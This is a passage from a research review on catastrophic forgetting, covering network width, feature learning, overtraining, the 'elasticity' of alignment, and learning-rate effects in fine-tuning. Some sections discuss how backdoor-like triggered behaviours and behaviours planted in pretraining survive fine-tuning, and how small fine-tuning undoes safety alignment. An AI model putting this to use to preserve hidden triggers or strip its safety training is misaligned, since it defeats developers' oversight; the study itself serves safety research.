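Here $f(x)$ is the network's output and $y_B$ is the correct answer for $x_B$. The kernel $K$ is the inner product of two gradients, each listing how sensitive one output is to every weight. $K$ is large when the two outputs depend on the same weights in the same way. Graldi, Breccia and colleagues write $K$ as a sum over layers in *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025). Each term multiplies the similarity of the two examples' features by the similarity of the gradients at that layer, so less overlap between features makes $K$ smaller.

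In an extremely wide lazy network, $K$ stays constant during training, which makes forgetting predictable but does not eliminate it. In the example above, each of the $N$ weights moves by $1/\sqrt{N}$, so the weight vector moves a distance of 1 at any width. If $K$ between the two tasks is large, the old outputs shift even though the features do not change. *To Retain or to Adapt?* (2026) simulated lazy networks without nonlinear units and found that extra width added capacity but did not remove the basic trade-off between tasks.

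### Spare capacity

A larger network may also have room to store a new skill without overwriting an old one. Suppose a linear model must preserve 100 old answers. With 1,000 weights, the weights can move in at least 900 independent directions without changing any of those answers. With 150 weights, there may be only 50 such directions, too few to fit 100 unrelated new answers.

But gradient descent follows the slope of the new task's loss, whether or not that direction spares the old answers. In *Wide Neural Networks Forget Less Catastrophically*, Mirzadeh, Chaudhry and colleagues (2022) proved that two kinds of model with the same capacity can forget by different amounts. One has a single layer of weights. The other has two layers with nothing nonlinear between them, so it can represent the same functions.

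An invented example shows how this happens. Task A is to answer 1 to the input (1, 0), and task B is to answer 1 to the input (0, 1). In the single-layer model, each task uses its own weight, so learning B doesn't change the answer to A. The two-layer model multiplies the inputs by $u_1$ and $u_2$, adds the results, and multiplies the sum by a shared weight $v$. Suppose that after learning A it has $u_1 = 1$, $u_2 = 0.5$ and $v = 1$. Its answer to B is 0.5, and gradient descent with very small steps corrects this by raising both $u_2$ and $v$, to about 0.83 and 1.20. The increase in $v$ also raises the answer to A from 1 to about 1.20, although the model could have learned B perfectly by changing $u_2$ alone.

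How much a network forgets also depends on how it organizes a skill. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, compared very small networks that computed the same function but differed internally. One task was the V-shaped function $y = |x|$. In a network built by hand to encode the symmetry once, a single weight sets the slope on both sides. The researchers repeatedly trained each network on the positive side only, first toward a different slope and then back to the original. The hand-built networks forgot much less of the negative side than ordinary trained networks. This advantage depends on the new data fitting the network's structure. Examples that break the symmetry, or too large a jump in slope, can destroy it.

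Spare capacity therefore makes it possible to learn without forgetting, but does not ensure that training will find such a solution.

### The dispute over width

Mirzadeh and colleagues tested width directly by training networks from random weights on one of two series of tasks. One series had five tasks, each showing handwritten digits rotated by a different angle. The other, split CIFAR-100, divided 100 categories of small photographs into 20 tasks. Each network made five passes, or epochs, through the data for each task.

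On the digits, increasing the width of a two-layer network from 32 to 2,048 units cut average forgetting from 36.9 to 26.7 points. On the photographs, making a 10-layer network eight times as wide cut it from 37.3 to 29.4 points. The wider networks also learned each new task slightly better, so they did not forget less because they had learned less. Greater depth had no such benefit, as comparisons between networks of roughly equal size show:

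| Tasks | Layers | Width | Parameters | Average forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated digits | 2 | 256 units | 269,000 | 31.4 points |
| Rotated digits | 8 | 128 units | 217,000 | 35.4 points |
| Split CIFAR-100 | 10 | 8 times the base | 3.72 million | 29.4 points |
| Split CIFAR-100 | 16 | 4 times the base | 3.24 million | 37.0 points |
| Split CIFAR-100 | 28 | 3 times the base | 3.58 million | 36.2 points |

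In the wider networks, the gradients of different tasks were closer to orthogonal and the weights ended nearer to where they had been after the first task. Both findings fit the mechanisms above. In the deeper digit networks, gradients in the first layer were larger, which may have pushed the weights further from the old solution.

*On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks* (Wenger, Dangel and Kristiadi, 2023) repeated the test with longer training. It too found that forgetting fell steadily with width in a shallow network trained on rotated digits. In 10-layer networks trained on photographs, forgetting fell with width after five epochs per task, but not after 50. The weights of these networks moved a long way even at the largest widths, so the networks were not in the lazy regime.

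Wenger and colleagues attribute most of the benefit at five epochs to poor learning. Their wider networks reached lower accuracy on each new task, so they had less accuracy to lose. Poor learning cannot explain the original result, because the wider networks of Mirzadeh and colleagues learned new photographs better, averaging 87.5% accuracy just after training against 81.1% for the narrowest. The results may differ because Mirzadeh and colleagues chose the best settings for each network from a grid, while Wenger and colleagues used one learning rate for all widths.

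### How feature learning could settle the dispute

Graldi and colleagues argue that width reduces forgetting only when it also makes training lazier. They trained ResNets on split CIFAR-10, which divides ten categories into five tasks of two categories each. They used two parameterizations, which are rules for how quantities such as the output scale and the learning rate depend on width.

The neural tangent parameterization (NTP) follows the $1/\sqrt{N}$ rule of the worked example, so features change less in wider networks. The maximal update parameterization (μP) divides the output by a further factor proportional to $\gamma_0\sqrt{N}$ and multiplies the learning rate by a factor proportional to $\gamma_0^2 N$. With this smaller output scale, many tiny feature changes no longer add up to a large enough change in the output, so each feature has to move by an amount proportional to $\gamma_0$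 at any width. $\gamma_0$ therefore sets the strength of feature learning, from lazy training near 0 to full feature learning at 1.

Forgetting fell as the networks grew wider under NTP, but not under μP with $\gamma_0 = 1$, because widening a network under NTP also reduces its feature learning, while μP with a fixed $\gamma_0$ changes only the width. Graldi and colleagues made the two parameterizations identical at a width of 64 with $\gamma_0 = 1$, so widening a network to $N$ under NTP is equivalent to using μP with $\gamma_0 = \sqrt{64/N}$. At a width of 4,096, $\gamma_0$ is 0.125, so the wider NTP network has one-eighth of the feature learning.

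The researchers then varied $\gamma_0$ at several widths. At low values, the features barely changed, forgetting was low, and wider networks forgot less. Above a threshold, feature change and forgetting both rose sharply, and extra width no longer reduced forgetting. At every width, average accuracy over all five tasks was highest at $\gamma_0 \approx 0.1$. Networks learned new tasks poorly at lower values, and raising $\gamma_0$ further improved their learning only slightly while greatly increasing forgetting. But when a network trained on all ten categories at once, more feature learning always improved accuracy.

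The results of Wenger and colleagues fit this account. When Graldi and colleagues trained NTP networks for longer, the features changed more, forgetting increased, and the benefit of width shrank. *On the Theory of Continual Learning with Gradient Descent for Neural Networks* (Taheri, Ghosh and Mazumdar, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion through a proof for a simple network with one hidden layer. One term in the paper's upper limit on forgetting grows as $T^2/\sqrt{m}$, where $T$ is the number of training steps per task and $m$ is the width. Going from 5 to 50 epochs multiplies this term by 100, and the network would have to be 10,000 times wider to offset that. Because this is an upper limit, actual forgetting may grow more slowly.

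Feature learning may also explain the results on depth. Under both NTP and μP, adding layers makes features change more. Graldi and colleagues found that depth did not affect forgetting when they used an adjusted version of μP that keeps feature change constant as layers are added. They describe this evidence as preliminary.

It is less certain that feature learning alone causes the sharp rise in forgetting. The learning rate in these experiments grew with the square of $\gamma_0$, and Graldi and colleagues suggest that it may have become too high at large $\gamma_0$, which could have caused the rise. Repeating the experiment with the best learning rate at each $\gamma_0$ would help separate the effect of feature learning from that of the learning rate.

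### Similar tasks and pretraining

The best amount of feature learning depends on how similar the tasks are. Graldi and colleagues made versions of a digit-recognition task by shuffling some of the pixels differently for each one, and measured similarity as the share of pixels left unshuffled. When the tasks were more similar, features changed less at any given $\gamma_0$, forgetting started to rise at a higher $\gamma_0$, and the best $\gamma_0$ moved toward 1.

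On TinyImageNet, a collection of photographs in 200 categories, the effect of width depended on the number of categories per task. With only two per task, width did not reduce forgetting. With 40, strong feature learning eventually reduced forgetting, and wider networks forgot less. In these runs, the first task had taught the network features that also suited the later tasks. Beyond a certain $\gamma_0$, the network therefore became lazy after learning these features, and the later tasks caused no further increase in feature change.

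This could explain why Ramasesh and colleagues found a benefit of size only after pretraining. Their result also qualifies the finding that depth does not help, because their ResNets differed only in depth. The ResNets trained from scratch also had much more opportunity to change their features, since they trained for 15,000 steps per task, compared with about 500 for the pretrained ones.

### What may carry over to language models

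Fine-tuning a language model resembles the TinyImageNet case with 40 categories per task, because pretraining has already produced features that suit many kinds of text. If a new task can use these features, the model can learn it without changing them much. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion found signs of this in four language models with 1 billion parameters each (*(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, 2026). When they fine-tuned a model to the same training loss at different learning rates, lower rates changed its features less and preserved more of its general abilities. Each model had the same number of parameters in every run, so capacity alone cannot explain the difference.

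These experiments support a link between feature change and forgetting in language models, but they did not vary width. Larger language models usually have more layers as well as wider ones, so comparing model sizes does not isolate the effect of width. The value of 0.1 for $\gamma_0$ comes from the image tasks, and there is no reason to expect the same value for text.

The $1/\sqrt{N}$ argument also assumes plain gradient descent, but developers usually train language models with optimizers such as Adam. Adam rescales the steps so that each weight moves by roughly the learning rate, even if its gradient is small. At a fixed learning rate, the weights in a wider network therefore move about as far as those in a narrower one. Each feature in the wider network sums more inputs, so it can change more. For example, if every weight moves by 0.00001 in the direction that raises a feature and every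 input has size 1, the feature rises by 0.01 with 1,000 inputs and by 0.1 with 10,000. This could help explain why some larger language models forgot more when researchers used the same learning rate for every size, although none of those studies measured feature change.

### What the mechanisms predict for any stored behavior

All three mechanisms should apply to conditional policies as well as to useful skills, although none of the experiments above tested a conditional policy.

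If overlap governs forgetting, a behavior will survive fine-tuning when the kernel $K$ between the training inputs and the behavior's own inputs is small. In the language models that switch to French after three Latin words, fine-tuning on English should barely affect the switch if the Latin words activate features that ordinary English text rarely activates. Training on texts that contain the Latin words should affect it strongly, because $K$ is large between similar inputs. A useful but rarely used skill would be protected in the same way, and training on inputs similar to its own would damage it just as easily.

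An old behavior can survive in a larger network because spare capacity leaves room for the new skill alongside it. The new task's loss does not reward freeing the space the old behavior uses. The behavior can still change by accident if it shares weights with the new skill, but the change need not weaken it. In the two-layer example, the answer to A changed this way, rising from 1 to 1.20.

Lazy training can also change a model's answer to a trigger while leaving intact the features that detect the trigger. The behavior would then be suppressed, meaning that it is absent but returns easily with further training. Training would probably have to change those features too in order to erase the behavior, so that the model would have to relearn it from the start. Stronger feature learning could do this, but it could also damage the features that useful skills depend on.

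## How the amount of pretraining changes what is kept

Ramasesh and colleagues found that a vision transformer forgot less after longer pretraining. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) showed in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* that longer pretraining can have the opposite effect in language models. The vision experiments measured how much the network forgot of a small task it had learned after pretraining, whereas Springer and colleagues measured the loss of abilities learned during pretraining.

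### When more pretraining makes the final model worse

Springer and colleagues used OLMo-1B, an open 1-billion-parameter model whose developers released copies saved during pretraining, called checkpoints. They took six checkpoints, ranging from 0.04 to 3.1 trillion tokens of pretraining, and fine-tuned each on 180,000 instructions and responses from the Anthropic-HH dataset. For each checkpoint, they kept the learning rate that gave the best instruction following.

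Before fine-tuning, checkpoints with more pretraining always scored better. After fine-tuning, the checkpoint with about 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower on instruction following than the one with 2.3 trillion, and about 2% lower on a test of science questions. Overall, it performed at the level of the 1.5-trillion-token checkpoint. Springer and colleagues call this effect, in which pretraining beyond some number of tokens lowers performance after later changes to the model, catastrophic overtraining.

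The 7-billion-parameter OLMo model showed no such decline with up to 3 trillion tokens. This may be because it is larger, or because it had much less pretraining per parameter. The decline in OLMo-1B began at around 2.5 trillion tokens, or 2,500 per parameter, while 3 trillion tokens is about 430 per parameter for the larger model. If the threshold depends on this ratio, the larger model would reach it at about 17.5 trillion tokens.

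Another weakness of the OLMo-1B comparison is that all its checkpoints came from one pretraining run in which the learning rate fell over time, so later checkpoints had a lower learning rate as well as more training tokens. Springer and colleagues therefore pretrained their own models, with 15, 30 and 90 million parameters, on 4 to 128 billion tokens, and lowered the learning rate to zero by the end of every run. They measured forgetting as the rise in perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) on web text.

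Overtraining also occurred when the 30-million-parameter model was fine-tuned with the best learning rate for each new task. More pretraining eventually worsened its perplexity on web text after fine-tuning on four of six tasks, including mathematics and code. On two of the six, even performance on the new task eventually got worse. A lower learning rate could reduce the damage to old abilities, but sometimes only by making the model learn less of the new task.

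### Weight changes of equal size

Springer and colleagues tested whether models with more pretraining forget more because fine-tuning moves their weights further. They added random noise of the same size to the weights of models with different amounts of pretraining, and it raised perplexity more in models trained on more tokens. Perplexity after the noise still fell with pretraining at first, because the model improved faster than its sensitivity to noise grew. It started to rise once the growing sensitivity outweighed the improvement, which happened earlier with larger noise.

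Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate also did more harm to models with more pretraining, even though it moved the weights about the same distance regardless of the amount of pretraining.

The curvature estimate from the discussion of a single training step explains part of this. It predicts that adding random noise of standard deviation $\gamma$ to every weight raises the loss by $\tfrac{1}{2}\gamma^2\,\mathrm{Tr}(H)$ on average, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. The same noise therefore does more damage if pretraining has increased the curvature. But for changes as large as those in fine-tuning, the measured loss was well above this prediction, so increased curvature at the starting point is only part of the explanation.

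### A linear model of growing sensitivity

Springer and colleagues also proved that sensitivity grows in a simple network that multiplies its input by two $d \times d$ matrices in turn. The network is pretrained to reproduce a fixed linear map. This map can be split into $d$ independent features with strengths $\sigma_1 > \sigma_2 > \dots$, and a network that starts with very small weights learns them one at a time, strongest first.

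The network stores a feature of strength $\sigma_n$ as $\sqrt{\sigma_n}$ in each matrix. Noise in one matrix therefore gets multiplied by $\sqrt{\sigma_n}$ from the other, which creates an error that was absent before the network learned the feature. If the noise has standard deviation $\gamma$, learning feature $n$ changes the loss after noise by

$$2d\gamma^2\sigma_n - \sigma_n^2$$

The first term is the extra damage from noise, and the second is the benefit of knowing the feature. With $d = 100$ and $\gamma = 0.05$, $2d\gamma^2$ is 0.5. Learning a feature of strength 2 then changes the loss by 1 − 4 = −3, a large improvement. Learning a feature of strength 0.4 changes it by 0.20 − 0.16 = +0.04, so the loss would have been lower if pretraining had stopped before the network learned that feature. The network learns strong features first, so the harm always comes late in pretraining.

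A similar argument applies to fine-tuning. The new task uses the same features at different strengths. Fine-tuning moves each learned feature from its old strength to the new one, while a feature that pretraining never reached stays at zero. Suppose a feature has strength 1 in the old task and 3 in the new one. If the network never learned it, the error on the old task is $1^2 = 1$. If the network learned it and fine-tuning then raised it to 3, the error is $(3-1)^2 = 4$, so the extra pretraining makes the error larger. If the new task needs a strength of only 1.5, the error is $(1.5-1)^2 = 0.25$, and the extra pretraining helps.

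In this model, extra pretraining therefore does harm only if the new task conflicts strongly enough with the old one. A penalty on moving away from the pretrained network reduces the harm. In the first example, a penalty that stops the feature halfway, at 2, lowers the old-task error from 4 to 1 but leaves an error of 1 on the new task. The theorem that overtraining is inevitable without such a penalty assumes a conflict of this kind and covers only linear networks.

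### Token count or learning-rate decay?

*Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (Watts, Li and colleagues, including Springer, 2026) is a larger study that confirmed the growing sensitivity and found ways to reduce it. The researchers pretrained models with 20, 60 and 150 million parameters on 4 to 192 billion tokens and fine-tuned them more than 3,500 times. They compared forgetting frontiers, so a poor choice of fine-tuning rate cannot explain their results.

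With the usual optimizer, AdamW, models became more sensitive as pretraining grew longer. Watts and colleagues compared AdamW with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM). At each step, SAM moves the weights slightly in the direction that raises the loss, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights. This favors flat regions, where small weight changes do little harm. In a 60-million-parameter model pretrained on 192 billion tokens, learning code to a given level raised the pretraining loss by about 0.5 after AdamW and 0.1 after SAM. This gap widened with longer pretraining. Watts and colleagues also tried SAM for only the final 50 billion tokens of pretraining, on a 1-billion-parameter model that had already trained on 4 trillion. After training on mathematics, this model forgot 31% less than one pretrained with the standard recipe.

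Rofin and colleagues attribute overtraining to the falling learning rate in pretraining rather than to the number of tokens alone. They examined two models, SmolLM3-3B and Apertus 8B, whose developers kept the learning rate constant for most of pretraining and lowered it at the end. Estimated curvature stayed level during the constant phase and rose steeply once the rate fell. In SmolLM3, forgetting after fine-tuning jumped at the same point.

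Rofin and colleagues tested this explanation directly but did not confirm it. They continued SmolLM3's pretraining for 2,000 steps, once with a constant learning rate and once with a falling one, and curvature changed similarly in both runs. They suspect that the runs were too short or that changing the pretraining data distorted the results.

Watts and colleagues provide better evidence that the learning-rate schedule matters. They held pretraining at 192 billion tokens and varied only the length of the final decay phase. The shortest phase, 5% of training, gave the best forgetting frontier, although 20% gave the best model before fine-tuning. The number of tokens may still have a separate effect. In Springer and colleagues' controlled runs, every model's learning rate fell to zero, and forgetting still grew with tokens. But the longer runs also spent more steps at low learning rates. Separating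 the two causes would require runs of different lengths with the same number of low-rate steps.

What a model keeps also depends on how fine-tuning begins. Patil, Lobacheva and colleagues (2026), in *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift*, repeated the OLMo-1B experiment, but began with the pretraining loss and steadily shifted the weight to the instruction data. This reduced the damage from overtraining, so a heavily pretrained model can lose less than it does in ordinary fine-tuning.

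Vision and language models also differ on a related measure. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) tests whether a small disturbance during fine-tuning leads a network to a solution separated from the original one by a region of higher loss. Longer pretraining made small vision models more stable in this sense but sometimes made the language models MultiBERT and OLMo less stable, and the cause of the difference is unknown.

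### The elasticity account

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) ask in *Language Models Resist Alignment* why a little further training so easily undoes a model's alignment, the training that makes it behave as its developers intend. They propose that language models are elastic, meaning that after fine-tuning they tend to return to their pretrained behavior when something disturbs them. They suggest this happens because the pretraining dataset is so much larger than the alignment dataset.

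Their theory treats a language model as a way to compress text. A token to which the model gives probability $p$ takes $-\log_2 p$ bits to encode, so better prediction means a shorter code. One model compresses three datasets together: a large one $D_1$, such as pretraining text, a small one $D_2$, such as alignment data, and an even smaller disturbance $D_3$. Let $k = |D_1|/|D_2|$, which is much larger than 1, and $l = |D_3|/|D_2|$, which is much smaller than 1. The theorem gives the effect of a growing disturbance on the normalized compression rates $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ of the first two datasets:

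$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl} = \Theta\!\left(k\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right), \qquad \frac{d\gamma_1}{dl} > 0, \qquad \frac{d\gamma_2}{dl} > 0$$

The symbol $\Theta$ means the two sides are equal up to a constant factor. Ji and colleagues interpret a rising $\gamma$ as worse compression, so the model forgets both datasets, but it forgets the small one about $k$ times faster.

The theorem depends on several assumptions. All text consists of 0s and 1s, arranged as a tree in which each path is a possible response. The model represents the pooled tree perfectly down to some depth and not at all below it, and this depth increases with the number of parameters. The three datasets are independent, and their probabilities follow the same Pareto distribution, in which a few responses are much more common than the rest. Ji and colleagues consider this choice of distribution the main limitation of the theory.

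Suppose that pretraining used 1 trillion tokens, alignment 1 billion, and the disturbance 10 million. Then $k$ is 1,000 and $l$ is 0.01. If the constant factor is 1, a disturbance that adds 0.0001 bits per token to the code for pretraining text adds about 0.1 bits per token to the code for alignment data. The total increase for each dataset is 100 million bits. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the stiffer spring less.

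### Problems with the theorem

A simpler argument also gives the factor of 1,000, but with a different sign. Let $L_1$ and $L_2$ be the average losses on the two datasets. A model that fits the pooled data as well as possible minimizes $kL_1 + L_2$. At a minimum, a very small change in the model leaves this total the same, so

$$k\,\Delta L_1 + \Delta L_2 = 0, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \Delta L_2 = -k\,\Delta L_1$$

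The loss on the small dataset does change 1,000 times as much, but in the opposite direction. In the example, a disturbance that raises the loss on pretraining text by 0.0001 bits per token would lower the loss on alignment data by 0.1 bits per token. The theorem requires both losses to rise at these rates, which a small disturbance cannot cause. The proof by Ji and colleagues gets two positive rates because it drops a term as large as the ones it keeps. Their definition of $\gamma$ also conflicts with the accompanying text. It subtracts the compression rate from a constant, so a higher $\gamma$ means better compression, but the text treats a lower $\gamma$ as better.

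Part of the idea is still true. If the new data resemble pretraining text, $L_1$ falls slightly and $L_2$ rises 1,000 times as much. But the outcome then depends on the content of the new data as well as the sizes of the datasets.

A more basic difficulty is that developers train on these datasets one after another instead of pooling them, so the pretraining text contributes nothing to the gradient in later stages. A well-aligned model is then close to a minimum of $L_2$ alone, not of the pooled loss, and the ratio of dataset sizes no longer determines what a weight change will damage. For example, the smallest ResNet of Ramasesh and colleagues lost nearly all its accuracy on its huge pretraining dataset. The results of Springer and colleagues are also hard to reconcile with the theorem. Under the theorem, a larger pretraining dataset should make pretrained abilities harder to damage, but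 in their experiments these abilities became easier to damage.

### Experiments on resistance and rebound

Ji and colleagues also tested elasticity directly, and these results do not depend on the theorem. They first tested resistance, the tendency of a pretrained model to keep its original behavior. They fine-tuned three Llama models on each of three datasets and saved an early, a middle and a late version. They then trained earlier versions on the answers of later ones (forward) and later versions on the answers of earlier ones (backward). The training loss was lower in the backward direction in all 27 comparisons. For the early and late versions of the two Llama 2 models, the losses were:

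| Fine-tuning data | 7 billion, backward | 7 billion, forward | 13 billion, backward | 13 billion, forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (instructions) | 0.1666 | 0.2346 | 0.1835 | 0.2345 |
| TruthfulQA (truthful answers) | 0.2011 | 0.2542 | 0.1825 | 0.2429 |
| BeaverTails (safe answers) | 0.2845 | 0.2883 | 0.2464 | 0.2606 |

Model size made no consistent difference. When it increased from 7 to 13 billion parameters, the gap as a share of the forward loss shrank from 29% to 22% on Alpaca, but grew from 21% to 25% on TruthfulQA and from 1% to 5% on BeaverTails. The lower backward loss is weak evidence of resistance, because the two directions use different answers and one set may be easier to predict. The late version has also had more training on the same kind of data, which could lower its loss in either direction.

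The experiments on rebound are more relevant to removal. Ji and colleagues fine-tuned models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of a desired behavior, such as writing positive film reviews or giving safe answers, and then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B lost the desired behavior quickly at first and more slowly later. Models that had trained on more examples of the desired behavior started with better scores but dropped faster and ended up worse.

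This last result conflicts with the theorem. Ten times as much alignment data makes $k$ ten times smaller, so the model should lose the behavior more slowly. Ji and colleagues suggest that the model loses the behavior quickly at first because it is far from its pretrained behavior, then more slowly as it gets close. That may be right, but it explains the result by distance rather than dataset size.

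Rebound increased with both model size and pretraining. Among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, the larger ones declined faster at first and more slowly later. The same pattern appeared with more pretraining in TinyLlama checkpoints, both across those trained on 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0 trillion tokens and across earlier ones trained on 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0 trillion. On film reviews, both trends also held when the researchers used DPO for the opposing training. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model rebounded as well.

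The trend with pretraining has another possible explanation. If longer pretraining makes a model more sensitive to every weight change, as Springer and colleagues found, then a few opposing examples will also change its recent behavior faster, even if the model has no special tendency to return to its pretrained state. An experimenter could test this by training an aligned model toward a third behavior, different from both the aligned and the pretrained one. Elasticity predicts a slower change toward the third behavior than back toward the pretrained one, whereas general sensitivity predicts a fast change in both directions.

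### Later work on elasticity

*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* applies the idea to single training examples. Its researchers took two aligned models and fine-tuned each on 3,000 harmless examples, choosing either those with the largest gradients or those with moderate ones. They then measured KL divergence, the distance between two models' output probabilities:

| Model | Examples | Distance to pretrained model | Distance to aligned model | Attacks that succeeded |
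|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Large gradients | 0.14 | 0.25 | 18.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Moderate gradients | 0.18 | 0.17 | 5.8% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | Large gradients | 0.51 | 0.14 | 15.1% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | Moderate gradients | 0.68 | 0.06 | 4.9% |

An attack here is a harmful request, and it succeeds if the model complies. Examples with large gradients left both models less safe and closer to their pretrained versions, as elasticity predicts. But these examples mostly called for short answers, unlike the wordy ones an aligned model usually gives. Learning to answer briefly may by itself have moved the models toward pretrained behavior. In the final layer, the large gradients pointed slightly more toward the pretrained weights than the moderate ones did, but there was no difference in the middle layers.

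*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) replaces the compression argument with a model of training. It describes each change in behavior as the result of a driving force from the new data and an opposing rebound force inside the network. The strength of the rebound depends on how narrow the target behavior is, rather than on the size of the pretraining dataset. This model doesn't assume pooled data, and experimenters can test its prediction while keeping pretraining fixed.

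### Early lessons and late additions

More pretraining may protect what pretraining taught while making anything learned later, good or bad, easier to lose. When Ji and colleagues reversed their film-review experiment, teaching negative reviews first and positive ones second, the models rebounded in the same way, again more strongly at larger sizes. A harmful habit learned from a small fine-tuning dataset might therefore be easy to train away for the same reason that safe behavior is.

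There is some direct evidence that when a model sees training data affects how much it retains. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares two groups of models with 135 million parameters. One group saw post-training data only after pretraining, and the other also saw some of it during pretraining. After further fine-tuning on something else, the second group kept more of what the data had taught in all four training pipelines tested. The same could hold for behaviors that someone plants in pretraining data.

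Other results show that models do not always retain what they learn early better than what they learn later. Longer pretraining made language models' pretrained abilities more fragile, and it helped vision transformers keep a small task that they learned afterwards. However, that small task did not contradict the pretraining, whereas the rebound experiments trained models on the exact opposite of what they had just learned. The rebound experiments therefore show how quickly opposing examples can reverse recent learning, but not whether that learning would fade during unrelated training.

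If a model learned an unwanted behavior in pretraining and developers later train against it with a few thousand examples, the training would suppress the behavior without erasing it, and rebound toward the pretrained state would bring it back as soon as new data favored it. If the behavior came from fine-tuning instead, rebound would help to remove it, but could also remove the useful behavior that developers added at the same stage.

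## Learning rate and the source of the training data

Someone fine-tuning an existing model can choose the learning rate and the training examples, but not the model's size or pretraining. Researchers disagree about which of the two choices matters more for forgetting. Some attribute forgetting to SFT's use of example answers that the model didn't generate. Others attribute it to high learning rates, because much of the forgetting disappears at lower ones.

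### How far a run moves the weights

The number of steps in a run is the number of examples times the number of epochs, divided by the batch size (the number of examples in each step). When Joshi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 4,046 examples of tool use for two epochs, a batch size of 16 gave about 506 steps and a batch size of 64 gave about 126.

The optimizer, a version of Adam, moves each weight by roughly the learning rate at each step, so the learning rate times the number of steps gives a rough upper limit on how far one weight can move. This limit is 0.0051 for a rate of 0.00001 with the small batches, and only slightly higher, 0.0063, for a rate of 0.00005 with the large batches.

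A weight reaches this ceiling only if every step moves it in the same direction. If the directions are unrelated, the distance grows with the square root of the number of steps. It is then about 0.00022 for the first run and 0.00056 for the second, so the second run, which takes fewer but larger steps, ends 2.5 times as far from the start. Larger batches widen the gap because averaging over more examples makes the directions of successive steps more similar.

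Two runs can also learn a task equally well while moving the weights by different distances. New-task accuracy levels off once the model answers most questions correctly, but the damage to old abilities keeps growing, roughly with the square of the distance. In a hypothetical example, moving the weights by 1 unit raises new-task accuracy from 40% to 65% and increases old-task loss by 0.02. Moving them by 2 units instead raises accuracy to only 66% but increases old-task loss by 0.08.

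Lowering the learning rate reduces forgetting only up to a point. Marek and colleagues fine-tuned models with 6 million parameters from English to Spanish until the models reached a fixed loss. At low rates, halving the rate doubled the number of steps but barely reduced forgetting further, because the model followed nearly the same path in smaller steps.

The total amount the weights change does not by itself explain forgetting. Joshi and colleagues tracked it with three measures, and none of the three separated the runs that forgot catastrophically from those that did not. The direction of the change probably matters too. In the small networks Peng and colleagues studied, a tiny share of directions caused most of the damage.

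### Similar gains with less forgetting

The two tool-use runs above are the ones in which giving up 1.03 points of new-task accuracy kept 9.27 points of earlier ability. This comparison averages six earlier abilities, three of which appear here:

| Qwen2.5-7B | Tool use | Average of six earlier abilities | Following instructions | Writing code | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 41.24% | 64.97% | 73.26% | 64.02% | 71.76% |
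| Rate 0.00001, batch size 16 | 66.32% | 63.54% | 69.86% | 61.18% | 71.57% |
| Rate 0.00005, batch size 64 | 67.35% | 54.26% | 40.05% | 47.36% | 70.48% |

The tool-use test has 97 questions, so 1.03 points is one question. An experimenter who looked only at this test would choose the higher rate and lose almost half of the model's instruction-following score.

In their main experiments, Joshi and colleagues taught the model to answer chemistry questions, use tools, and answer questions from the US bar exam. They measured nine abilities the model already had: writing code, following instructions, answering truthfully, general knowledge, common sense, working out what a pronoun refers to, mathematics, resisting attempts to get around safety training, and refusing harmful requests. For each task they tried seven learning rates, from 0.000005 to 0.0001, with three batch sizes, and ran each of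 the 21 combinations three times.

They then chose the setting with the highest value of

$$U = \Delta_L + \Delta_R$$

where $\Delta_L$ is the gain on the new task and $\Delta_R$ is the change in the average of the nine earlier abilities, which is negative if the model forgets. They made this choice on one set of questions and reported results on another, except for tool use, where the test was too small to split.

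On chemistry, the rule selected a run that gained 34.6 points and lost 1.4 on the nine-ability average. Choosing by chemistry score alone gained another 2.2 points but lost another 7.1 on the average. The bar exam was harder to learn without forgetting. The best run gained 23.3 points but lost 9.9 on the average, with a 19-point drop in mathematics. This run ranked first because the rule gives a point on the new task the same weight as a point on the average. Under a stricter rule that allows an average loss of at most 2 points, the bar-exam gain was only 7.3.

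Each task had a critical learning rate above which forgetting became catastrophic. Joshi and colleagues set the threshold for catastrophic forgetting at an average drop of 12 points. Below the critical rate, models trained with a batch size of 16 generally learned the new task at least as well as those trained with larger batches, and forgot no more. A third epoch at a low rate improved performance on the new task slightly, but less than a higher rate did. Stopping early would not have prevented forgetting in the high-rate runs, because it began early in training. At the highest rate, scores on tests that require a written answer fell by 20 to 49 points, compared with 3 to 8 points on tests with fixed options.

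It is possible to find a good setting without testing the whole grid. A procedure that starts with small batches and lowers the rate whenever the model loses more than 2 points tested four settings instead of 21. It found the best setting for chemistry and tool use, and came within 2.72 points of the best $U$ for the bar exam. *SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities* also reports that a lower rate greatly reduces the loss of general ability at a comparable new-task score, though it does not always eliminate the loss.

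### The 14-billion-parameter check

The experiments that Joshi and colleagues ran on Qwen2.5-14B followed the same pattern. With the setting that maximized $U$ for each model, the results were:

| New task | Gain, 7 billion | Average loss, 7 billion | Gain, 14 billion | Average loss, 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 34.6 | 1.4 | 26.5 | 1.3 |
| Tool use | 28.5 | 2.8 | 7.6 | 1.6 |
| Bar exam | 23.3 | 9.9 | 19.9 | 5.3 |

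The larger model lost less on every task, but it also learned less, because it started with higher scores. The bar exam row gives the clearest comparison because the two models' gains are fairly close, and the larger model's loss is about half as large. This is weak evidence that size helps, but better evidence against the idea that larger Qwen2.5 models inherently forget more. The results of Riemer and colleagues had suggested that idea, but at a learning rate chosen for a smaller model.

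### Forgetting and the change in a model's answers

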